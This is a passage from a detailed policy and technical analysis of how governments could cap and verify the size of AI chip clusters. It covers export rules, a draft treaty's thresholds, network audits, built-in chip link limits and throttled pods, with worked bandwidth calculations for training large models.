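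The threshold is low compared with the one in the rule's predecessor, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. That rule would have let a customer receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS now counts access to chips rather than shipments.

Whether the exporter needs a licence therefore doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A centre that rents 700 of its 50,000 H100s to Chinese companies is under the threshold, while one that has only 800 but rents them all to Chinese companies is over it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that all covered companies receive. On that reading, ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold even if no customer's chips were connected to another's.

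Capacity at several sites counts together if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. The link can be digital as well as physical, and Holland & Knight describe the result as a single pooled resource. The test depends on how the operator runs the sites, so an auditor would look at the scheduling software and data copies before the cables. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and connected them itself, it is not obvious that the providers' sites would be "linked".

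The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving covered customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Centres that were already providing such access when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were not exported.

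BIS relies mainly on sellers to verify all this. An exporter must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including for any indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The exporter must also consider whether a permitted customer is training models for a covered one, which is much harder to learn from a customer list.

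Cloud companies hold much of the evidence. Their billing systems already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and bandwidth, and Ansari rates monitoring through these records as deployable today. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a customer can split its orders among several providers. The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can regulate the service without a new law. Congress has considered a bill to give BIS that power but has not passed it.

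### The draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold and also define when chips count as linked. Their "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building qualify even if they are not connected.

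The memory test covers some hardware that the performance test misses. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s count as a covered cluster under the memory test even though they fall well short of the performance threshold. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to make it harder to train a model across many small groups of chips.

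Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips by working back from the amount of training they want to prevent. At half of their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where the treaty requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, where it bans training. Few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and think the right limit might be 8 chips. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two, which is partly why they want to restrict research as well.

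The treaty permits larger clusters only at declared, monitored sites. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find its covered clusters, move them to declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and their associated interconnects, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. The country would also have to announce any plans to move chips 14 days ahead, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

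These terms regulate where chips are more strictly than how they are connected. The register includes interconnects, but the notice period applies to moving chips, so an operator could recable a hall without announcing it. That makes sense in a treaty whose inspectors would monitor what the chips are used for, but it would be a serious gap in a rule that capped cluster size.

### One set of chips under six tests

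A company might own 800 H100s in Warsaw, split evenly between two halls on opposite sides of the city. A 10-gigabit-per-second line connects the halls, and the company runs all the chips as one pool for its customers.

| Test | Result for the 800 chips |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical cap of 500 chips linked at 25 gigabits per second or more | Complies, with two clusters of 400 |
| Hypothetical cap of 500 chips per owner | Breaks the cap |
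| Executive Order 14110 | No report due, at under 2% of the performance threshold |
| November 2026 rule, with a Chinese company renting all the chips | Over the threshold, at 12.7 million TPP |
| November 2026 rule, with a French company renting them for its own use | Outside the rule |
| Draft treaty | Must be declared and monitored, since each hall is 25 times the limit |

If the company replaced its line with a 100-gigabit-per-second one, the first result would change to a violation, even though no chip had moved or changed hands. The other five results would stay the same.

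### Inspecting the network step by step

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for checking a cluster's wiring against a legal limit, so the following steps are inferred from how operators build networks. START I, a nuclear weapons treaty signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, is a partial precedent. It provided for an exchange of site diagrams, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years. The equivalent for a data centre would be a declared map of every chip, switch and cable.

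The auditor first compares the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with the declaration and any chip registry. Software on the servers can list every chip in minutes, but the operator controls that software, so the auditor should also open a random sample of servers. This step establishes how many chips could be linked.

Next comes the network equipment, which includes the cards that connect servers to the network, the switches, and the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light. At Meta's site each chip has two network cards for the main network, so there are about 166,000 cards to account for. The number of switches is a useful clue to cluster size because larger networks need more switches per chip. In the standard layout, called a fat tree, switches with k ports each can connect k³/4 machines at full speed, and the network needs 5k²/4 switches. With 64-port switches,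 that is 65,536 machines and 5,120 switches. If the operator had divided the same machines into 32 separate clusters of 2,048, each cluster would need only two layers and 96 switches, or 3,072 switches in total. An auditor who found 5,120 would therefore ask why the site had 2,048 extra switches. A count close to 3,072 proves less, because an operator willing to accept a slower connection between the clusters could join them with far fewer extra switches.

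Tracing cables is the most laborious step, and random sampling works badly for it. Suppose an operator has hidden 64 cables between two clusters among 100,000 cables in all. An auditor who traces 300 at random has about a 17% chance of finding any of them. Checking the boundary is more efficient. If each cluster has its own room, any hidden cable has to leave through a wall, floor or ceiling, and the auditor can account for every fibre in every duct. The number of fibres doesn't limit the connection's speed, because one pair can carry many signals on different wavelengths, so the auditor also has to examine the equipment at both ends.

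The auditor can then read the switch settings and the list each switch keeps of its neighbours, and compare both with the cable map. Operators often divide a network in software, so that two customers' chips share switches but cannot exchange data. A regulator would have to decide whether chips divided this way count as one cluster or two. An administrator can remove the division in minutes and restore it before the next visit, so a careful regulator would insist on physical separation.

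The auditor can then send test traffic from a chip in one cluster to a chip in another and measure how fast it arrives. If data gets through above the permitted speed, the clusters are linked, even if the map shows them as separate. A test in which nothing gets through is weaker evidence that they are separate, because the operator may have blocked the auditor's traffic or unplugged a cable before the test.

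All of this describes the network on one day, so the operator could join two clusters the day after an inspection and separate them before the next. Numbered seals on unused ports and duct covers would make this riskier for the operator, as would requiring switches to send the auditor a record of every change in their connections. Surprise visits would also help if inspectors reached the hall before anyone could pull out the cables.

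### Optical switches that rewire a cluster

Some data centres use optical circuit switches to change their wiring without anyone touching a cable. An ordinary switch reads each packet of data and forwards it electronically. An optical circuit switch uses devices such as tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, in effect creating a direct cable between two points. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but the whole change takes seconds because the equipment at each end has to restart the connection.

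Yoshizawa cites Google's TPU v4 systems, which already use this method. Each system has 4,096 chips, and 48 optical switches connect them in groups to suit each job. The same chips can form several small clusters in the morning and a single large cluster in the afternoon.

A cable map of such a system shows only which clusters are possible. Because the optical switch doesn't read the data, it lacks the traffic counters that an auditor would check on an ordinary switch. The auditor could demand a log of every command the switch received, but would have to trust the log. A simpler approach is to count all chips attached to the same optical switches as one cluster, however the operator has set the switches. This would treat Google's system as 4,096 linked chips even on days when it ran dozens of unrelated small jobs, and operators would object. They could comply by giving each group of chips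 its own optical switches, though they would lose some flexibility.

### Network taps and power meters

Instruments left in the data centre could monitor it between visits. Baker and colleagues examine two kinds. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, so that a trusted computer can check it against what the operator has declared. An analog sensor, such as a power meter, measures a physical sign of activity, and an auditor can compare the reading with what the declared work should produce.

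Baker and colleagues think operators could add both methods to existing chips, which matters because millions of chips without special safeguards are already in use. Much of the equipment still has to be developed. Engineers would need to design taps or find existing products that would work, build tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and set up small computing clusters that both sides trust to analyse the data. Researchers have not yet shown that they can use intercepted traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job, or that they can accurately predict how much power a job should draw. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably circumvent both methods until there is substantial progress.

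Their assessment concerns verifying which models, data and code an operator used, which is harder than enforcing the cluster rule's cap on linking. To enforce the cap, an auditor could put taps on the lines that leave each cluster and measure how much data passes and where it goes, without reading the contents. That would avoid most of the analysis and much of the worry about exposing secrets. But a tap can't detect traffic on a cable that bypasses it, so the auditor would still have to inspect the ducts.

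Power meters are better for detecting extra chips than extra cables. Meta's site has about 150 megawatts for 83,000 chips, or roughly 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. A hidden group of 72 chips would draw about 130 kilowatts, which is less than a thousandth of the site's power and too little to distinguish from daily changes in cooling. It would be much more obvious at the panels that feed individual rows of racks, because each panel can supply at most 197.5 kilowatts. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstate consumption and that sensors on the panels are more accurate. An auditor should therefore put meters on the panels rather than rely on the racks' own readings.

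Power meters might also give indirect evidence of a link. Chips that train one model work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. If two supposedly separate clusters showed the same pattern second by second, the auditor would have reason to look for a connection. This idea is untested, and an operator could blur the pattern by running dummy calculations. According to Ansari, there are no published error rates even for the simpler task of recognising AI training from power use alone. Programs that combine power, network and chip data have identified training with 95% accuracy, but the operators of the tested systems were not trying to deceive anyone.

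Until the instruments improve, people may be the better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well either would work if employees are loyal. Joining two large clusters requires technicians to lay the cables and engineers to configure the switches, and any of them could report it.

### Why a cap on ownership is easier to check

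Many of these checks would be unnecessary if the regulator capped how many chips each company or country could own. How the chips are used would not matter under such a cap, which would remove two of the three checks that Baker and colleagues set out. Inspectors would confirm the number of chips each owner declares and look for undeclared ones. They would not need to map the network or know what the chips are computing.

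An ownership count also stays valid for longer. A company has to acquire more chips to exceed a cap on ownership, and these cost tens of thousands of dollars each and leave records with sellers and shippers, whereas it may need only some cable and a few hours' work on chips it has already declared to exceed a cap on linking. The number of connections to rule out also grows quickly, because an operator with n separate clusters could join any of n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 45 possible violations for 10 clusters and 4,950 for 100.

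A company could get around an ownership cap by dividing its chips among subsidiaries or renting from others, so the regulator would have to trace control through chains of firms, as exporters must now do under the November 2026 rule. An ownership cap low enough to prevent a dangerous cluster would also prevent a cloud company from serving thousands of small customers. The main attraction of a cap on linking is that it would allow that business to continue.

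The two rules also conflict over where chips should be. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather chips into a few large sites, where inspectors can count them and watch how operators use them. But chips in one building are also the easiest to link. A regulator that cared mainly about linking could limit the number of chips per site, so that no hidden cable inside a site could create an illegal cluster. Auditors would then have to check only the chip count and the lines that leave the site. Operators would have to build more sites and give up the savings of large ones, and Meta would have to break up its five buildings unless the limit was at least 83,000 chips.

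## Chips built to connect only with a fixed group

An operator can rewire a cluster within hours, so a cable inspection shows the cluster's size only on the day of the visit. A limit built into the chips would last longer. If each chip stored a list of other chips and could open fast links only to those, an operator would gain very little by joining two clusters with a hidden cable.

### The October 2023 request

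The US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for designs of this kind in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened US limits on AI chips that October. The designs were meant to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train large models with dangerous capabilities, and the bureau said it could then exempt such chips from the controls. It wanted designs that would be difficult to circumvent, estimates of their cost and time to market, and evidence of demand.

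BIS also sketched an example in which a product would contain up to 256 AI chips, together with their ordinary processors and network cards. The chips would have fast links to one another, but in at least one direction, data could cross the product's boundary at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. Each device might prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in a tamperproof part of the silicon.

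Sharing one gigabyte per second (8 gigabits) among 256 chips would give each about 31 megabits per second, compared with the 800 gigabits per second that each chip has between groups of 72 in Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200s. A cap in one direction may be enough, because groups that train a model together must both send and receive gradients. The permitted group of 256 H100s is 16 times the limit in the later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but only a third of the number that triggers the November 2026 rule.

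NVIDIA had already sold chips with slower links. The original controls of October 2022 covered chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the speed criterion a year later, which brought both chips under control. The slower links did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The design in the BIS request would instead let chips communicate at full speed inside the group and only very slowly with chips outside it.

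### How a fixed set works

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, responded to the request with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper whose subtitle repeats the request's wording. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips. The first, the "fixed set", is a group of chips that can communicate at high speed only with each other. The second, offline licensing, reduces a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

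Kulp returned to the fixed set in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper based on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper describes a pod in which the maker authorises each chip in advance to connect only with the others. A root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds keys and checks software, would authenticate the connections. The paper does not specify the exact protocol, but it could use standard cryptographic methods.

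Each chip needs a private key and a matching public key, as it would for attestation. The maker signs a list of the public keys of all the chips in a set, either at the factory or when technicians install the chips, and every chip in the set stores the list. When someone connects two chips, each sends the other a challenge, as an auditor would, and checks the signed reply against the keys on its list. If both checks succeed, the chips agree on a temporary encryption key and open the link at full speed. If either check fails, the link stays closed or runs at the slow rate allowed for connections outside the set.

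Encryption is needed because a device spliced into the cable could otherwise wait for the checks to finish and then feed in data from an outsider. O'Gara and colleagues mention repeating the random challenge at intervals instead, but expect this to be less secure.

They also consider enforcing the limit in management software, switches or servers' main processors. Management software already gives operators detailed information about a cluster, but an operator could tamper with it. A switch has information only about its immediate neighbours, and a server's main processor may have none about how the rest of the network is arranged. If every chip stores a list, no device needs information about the whole network.

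An alternative design replaces the fixed list with a cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. This cap alone does not limit the size of a cluster. In one common method of pooling gradients, the chips form a ring and exchange data only with their neighbours, so in principle 10,000 chips could train one model with two partners each. A shared list avoids this problem because the chips on it connect only with one another.

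### Eight chips, one failure and a sale

For example, a server might have eight AI chips, A to H, and a list of their eight keys. Each of the 28 pairs of chips can open a fast link. If the owner runs a cable from H to chip J in the next server, J can prove that it is genuine, but its key is not on H's list, so the link stays slow. An owner with 1,000 of these servers has 8,000 chips in 1,000 separate sets.

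Suppose the owner reports that C has failed, and the maker supplies K as a replacement. The maker signs a new list with K in place of C, and the owner installs it on every chip except A. A still has the old list, so it accepts C. A and B also still accept each other, because each appears on the other's list, and B accepts K. If C was never broken, the owner now has nine connected chips.

The maker can close this gap by numbering the lists and designing the chips to open a fast link only if both chips hold lists with the same number. The chips must also be unable to return to an earlier list. The owner could still use C on its own or sell it, so the maker would want C returned, or proof that it was destroyed, before authorising K.

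A large data centre would replace chips routinely. If 5% of chips failed each year, an operator with 20,000 chips would need about 1,000 new lists a year. O'Gara and colleagues think failures may be a particular problem for fixed sets, and they list how to replace broken chips securely as an open research question. The safest policy would be to run the server with the remaining seven chips or replace all eight, but both waste working hardware.

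Reselling the whole group is simple because the keys and the list come with the chips. If the owner sells only A, B and C, the buyer can link those three but cannot add them to an existing set without a new list from the maker. Second-hand chips would therefore be worth more in complete sets. A regulator would still need a registry to find out who the new owner is, since the list identifies the chips, not their owners.

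The maker must also ensure that no chip is on more than one current list. A chip that belonged to two sets of eight could join 15 chips into one cluster. An auditor could search the maker's records for repeated keys and for lists longer than the rule allows, then test a random sample of chips to confirm that they enforce their lists. This would be much less work than tracing 100,000 cables, but it would not cover older chips without the feature, which an operator could connect freely.

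### Reporting, refusing and resizing

A chip could report its links, block unapproved ones, or accept a new limit after it has been sold. Proposals often combine these functions, though a government could adopt them separately.

To show which chips belong to a cluster, each chip would sign a statement identifying its firmware (built-in software) and the chips it is linked to. The auditor would challenge every declared chip, map the network from the signed replies, and check them against each other. If chip A's statement lists a link to chip B but B's statement omits it, or if A is linked to an undeclared chip, the auditor would have something to investigate.

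An operator could leave an entire cluster out of this exercise. If the cluster had no link to a declared chip, the replies would not reveal it, so the auditor would also need to compare the replies with a registry. Clusters contain several kinds of device from different suppliers, and O'Gara and colleagues regard it as an open question how to combine the devices' attestations into one reliable account.

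Chips can refuse unapproved links without sending anything to the auditor, so a fixed set could keep doing this for years in a building without an internet connection. But an auditor who receives no reports has to rely on the design, and would learn that someone had defeated it only from a visit or other evidence.

Resizing lets an authority change the limit by sending the chips a signed update. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), favours this version, which it calls "bandwidth bottlenecking". The exporter could adjust the limit as training methods changed, without waiting for new hardware. That would suit the draft treaty, whose limit of 16 chips might have to fall to 5 within a year.

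Raising the limit is easy because the owner wants the update, but an owner who expects a reduction can block the message. A larger limit would therefore need to expire, returning the chips to a smaller one unless they received a new permission. Unlike a permanently fixed set, this gives the authority continuing power over hardware it has already sold.

### What confidential computing provides

AI chips already have some of the necessary hardware, because cloud customers want to keep their data secret from the companies that run the machines. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing it, and lets the customer check that the chip is genuine. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks at startup that its firmware is signed, and can produce signed reports on its state. O'Gara and colleagues add that it can encrypt data on PCIe, the connection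 to the server's main processor. It lacks the equivalent hardware for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between AI chips.

NVIDIA says confidential computing on its Blackwell chips can protect data sent between chips over NVLink. In January 2026, it announced that its Vera Rubin racks would extend confidential computing to all 72 chips in a rack. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, but cited an earlier paper for this.

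This brings the reporting function closer, but it doesn't limit cluster size. A customer can confirm that 72 chips are genuine and that outsiders cannot read the traffic between them, then rent another rack. The security features are also designed for customers who want them to work. Under a limit on cluster size, the customer and the owner of the machines might both want them to fail.

### A separate processor for the rules

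Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the check into a separate security processor. In the design Ansari describes, this processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the data going in and out. It could restrict the chip to a fixed group by encrypting all traffic and holding keys only for approved chips. It could also count calculations or check what data a developer used in training.

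The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that the check be impractical to bypass without disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes publishing the whole design, so that every country could examine it, and letting the parties to an agreement approve changes jointly. A government might accept this arrangement more readily than a limit controlled from Washington.

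However, a flexible device is harder to secure, because a processor that can apply many rules needs more software, in which an attacker can look for mistakes. A fixed set needs only a short list and one comparison. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on the design, argues that the mechanism should be ready to deploy by 2027 to be most useful. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among ideas without a working prototype.

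### Keys, firmware and physical tampering

All of these designs depend on protecting the keys. If an attacker extracts a chip's private key, another device can impersonate that chip and join its set. The key that signs the lists is even more valuable, because anyone who holds it could authorise a set of any size. CNAS suggests that issuing a chip licence could require the agreement of several governments and companies, and the same safeguard would make sense for signing lists.

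The firmware must also be genuine, because an altered version could skip the comparison with the list. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module that would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Owners would then have to install fixes when researchers found flaws.

Even a chip with sound keys and firmware can send data out of its set by passing it over PCIe to the server's main processor, which can forward it to another set through an ordinary network card. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to be slower than a direct link, and suggest adding delays to make it less useful. BIS's example goes further by placing the processors and network cards inside the set, so the limit on outside communication applies to them too.

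Finally, the owner has the hardware and can open it. CNAS distinguishes tamper-proof devices, which would resist physical attacks, from tamper-evident ones, in which an attack leaves permanent traces. Tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine a random sample of chips on site. It would do little about smuggled chips, because no inspector would see them again.

Ansari separates the likely attackers by their resources. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in the software. Well-funded groups might measure a chip's power use to learn its keys, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. A state could cut and reconnect circuits inside the chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a greater danger in a state planting a flaw during design or production that affects every chip. The experiments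 by Dorschel and colleagues suggest that microscope images might not reveal such a flaw.

The argument about thousands of chips is weaker for a cluster limit, because a violator would not have to alter them all. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between sets. If one altered chip per set were enough, joining 10,240 chips would require altering 40 chips with sets of 256, or 1,280 with sets of eight. Smaller sets would therefore be more secure but less useful to legitimate customers.

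### How close the designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, starting with those that are ready to deploy. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to a product.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size imposed by equipment outside the chips | Near-term |
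| Attestation using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Attestation that could withstand a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Verification with FlexHEGs | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits built into the chips | Speculative |

The lowest rating seems harsh, because a fixed set would combine attestation with a simple rule about when to open a link. Ansari seems as doubtful about whether the limit would be useful as about how hard it would be to build. Nobody has calculated a speed for connections outside the set that would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific work, and better training methods could make any chosen speed obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues also list the right pod size and bandwidth as open questions.

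CNAS is more optimistic about the engineering. It estimates that leading companies could build the security features it proposes in 18 months to four years, with most of the difficulty in protecting chips from tampering. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies started at the end of 2026, they would finish the designs between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Until then, enforcing a cluster rule would require other checks.

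### Back doors, costs and lost sales

Chip companies object that a built-in control is a security hole. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He called such features a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip.

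CNAS also cites the Clipper chip as a design to avoid, and contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software without giving officials access to the user's data. It argues that controls on AI chips could work without secret monitoring, and it does not advocate a switch that someone could use at will. This is a good reply for a permanently fixed set, because the chips compare keys among themselves and send nothing to a government. It is weaker for a set that an authority can resize, because an attacker who stole the signing key or a government that misused it could break up a customer's cluster.

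A more general complaint is that buyers would not fully control the chips they had bought. A blog post by struct (2024) compares the proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and music they have bought. The comparison is fair. People have repeatedly broken such protections, so chip owners might try to do the same, and the owner of a billion-dollar cluster could afford a much more serious attempt.

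The extra circuitry would probably cost little. Ansari cites a design for off-switches that would put 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each on an H100. Together, the blocks would use up to about 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion transistors, although Ansari doubts that such small blocks could resist physical attacks. Sealed enclosures, security testing and delays to new products could cost much more, and there are no public estimates of what a complete fixed set would cost. CNAS wants the government to fund part of the research.

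Lost sales may worry companies more. Foreign customers could choose a rival's unrestricted chips, and suspicion alone can hurt trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied the allegations. CNAS proposes giving chips with approved security features easier access to export markets, so that the added sales could cover the cost of the features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly proposes letting less trusted countries import more chips if the chips have a "High Security" certificate. It lists fixed sets among the features that might qualify.

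Such a bargain works only if the ordinary rules are strict. *Conditional Export Controls* based its proposal on the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, BIS created a way to sell H200s to China that depends on conditions such as shipment totals but does not require limits on linking the chips. That gave NVIDIA less reason to develop a restricted version.

Congress has paid more attention to where chips are than to how many can connect. In July 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill with instructions for the Commerce Department to report on whether on-chip export controls are feasible. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location and the department to study further security mechanisms, but it would not have limited cluster size.

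NVIDIA has developed monitoring software, which customers can choose to install, that collects details such as a chip's firmware version and the server's total memory. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives maintenance and planning as the main reasons for collecting them. A cooperative operator could show these records to an auditor. But the software runs on the operator's own machines, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such management tools could enforce a limit on someone determined to evade it.

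## Limiting data flow between groups of chips

Until chips with built-in limits are widespread, a regulator could instead limit the data carried by the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. The chips in a pod would keep their fast links to one another, but all data entering or leaving the pod would pass through a throttle, a network device that caps the data rate. The cap would be high enough for a pod to answer users' questions in text, but far too low for many pods to train a large model together.

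### Pods, throttles and cameras

The throttle would have a physical switch with a slow setting of about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) and a fast one of about 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). An inspector or a security camera could read the switch's position without learning anything about the operator's code, models or data. Inspectors would also visit at random to look for new cables, and would monitor the supply of throttles and cables to make sure nobody had modified them to run faster.

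A violator would try to send data around the throttle, so any second, general-purpose network, like the one at Meta's site, would have to go through the throttle too. The violator could also use a hidden radio. A 5G phone can reach about 500 Mb/s, 500 times the slow setting, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Meta's cluster of 83,000 chips is already arranged in groups of 72, so it would need about 1,150 cages and at least as many throttles.

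Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 chips as a compromise. About ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but a model serves users more efficiently when it is spread over more chips. A regulator could also use smaller pods to limit which models an operator runs. For example, eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for a model that needs 810. The throttle does not stop an operator from training a small model inside one pod, whatever the pod's size.

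The idea comes from RAND's fixed sets, but a throttle can be fitted to chips already in use. However, the auditor needs continuing access to the building. If a government abandoned the agreement, an operator could reconnect the pods as fast as technicians could move the cables. Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They also see advantages in a reversible limit, because a government may be more willing to accept it and the parties could easily relax it if large training runs became safe.

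### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart choose the cap by working through one example, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024. Meta did most of the training on 128 groups of 128 H100s. Each group held a full copy of the model, processed its own share of the text, and exchanged gradients with the others after every batch.

A gradient has one number for each parameter. At 16 bits per number, and 8 bits to the byte, each pod has to send

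data per batch = parameters × bits per number / 8 = 405 billion × 16 / 8 = 810 GB

and receive the same amount back. A batch contained about 16.8 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and each of the 16,384 chips sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, or 40% of its rated speed. The time per batch is therefore

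time per batch = 6 × parameters × tokens / (chips × speed) = 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million / (16,384 × 400 trillion) = 6.2 seconds

and the pod needs

training bandwidth = 810 GB / 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s in each direction.

Running the finished model takes far less. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' input per second. If a pod of 128 chips works at the same rate per chip, it needs

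text bandwidth = (5,000 / 16) × 128 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Writing answers is slower than reading questions, at about 1,000 tokens per second on the same 16 chips, so a pod's output needs only 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure, for reading, to be safe. Gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text, so a cap anywhere between the two would separate training from answering questions.

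A violator would try to narrow the gap by sending less. Scher and Thiergart assume that a pod could compress its gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, which multiplies two results from separate experiments. On those assumptions, the pod needs to send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds:

reduced training bandwidth = (810 GB / 100) / (6.2 seconds × 100) = 13.1 MB/s.

They recommend a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. If the chips keep computing while the data moves, the run is limited by the slower of the two, so

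slowdown = needed bandwidth / cap = 13.1 MB/s / 125 KB/s ≈ 105.

Each exchange of 8.1 GB would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes a little over two months at the full rate and would take about 18 years at a hundredth of it. Scher and Thiergart offer the cap as an illustration and say that setting a real one would require help from AI developers.

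Independent evidence indicates that training depends more on the network than inference (running a finished model) does. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of real training and inference jobs and calculated how long each would take on slower networks. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 chips took nearly 30 times as long at 20 Gb/s as at the original 200 Gb/s, while a small Llama model answering questions on eight chips was barely affected. But a training run of xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 chips also hardly slowed, because computation took up most of its time. The slowest network in the study ran at 10 Gb/s, 10,000 times the proposed cap, so the results do not test the cap itself. They suggest that a milder limit, such as the 25 Gb/s in the draft treaty, might barely slow some large training runs.

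### Dividing a model by layers

The calculation so far assumes that every pod holds a whole copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next pod. The pods never have to send gradients for the whole model.

An activation is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. For a cap in bytes per second and 16-bit numbers,

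tokens per second = cap × 8 / (16 × width).

Scher and Thiergart imagine an operator who claims to be serving users with 128 pods but is secretly training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one section in each pod. Llama's width is 16,384. The violator chooses a width of only 5,000 to save bandwidth, which gives

125,000 × 8 / (16 × 5,000) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even if a further 100-fold compression raised this to 1,250, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's 2.6 million tokens per second.

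That comparison makes the cap look stronger than it is. If each pod holds as much of the new model as it would have held of Llama, every token takes 128 times as much computation, so the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without a cap. Reducing that to 1,250 tokens per second slows training by a factor of about 16. The violator would still be using 6% of the chips' normal training capacity, which might be worthwhile for a government that had many pods and could wait a few years.

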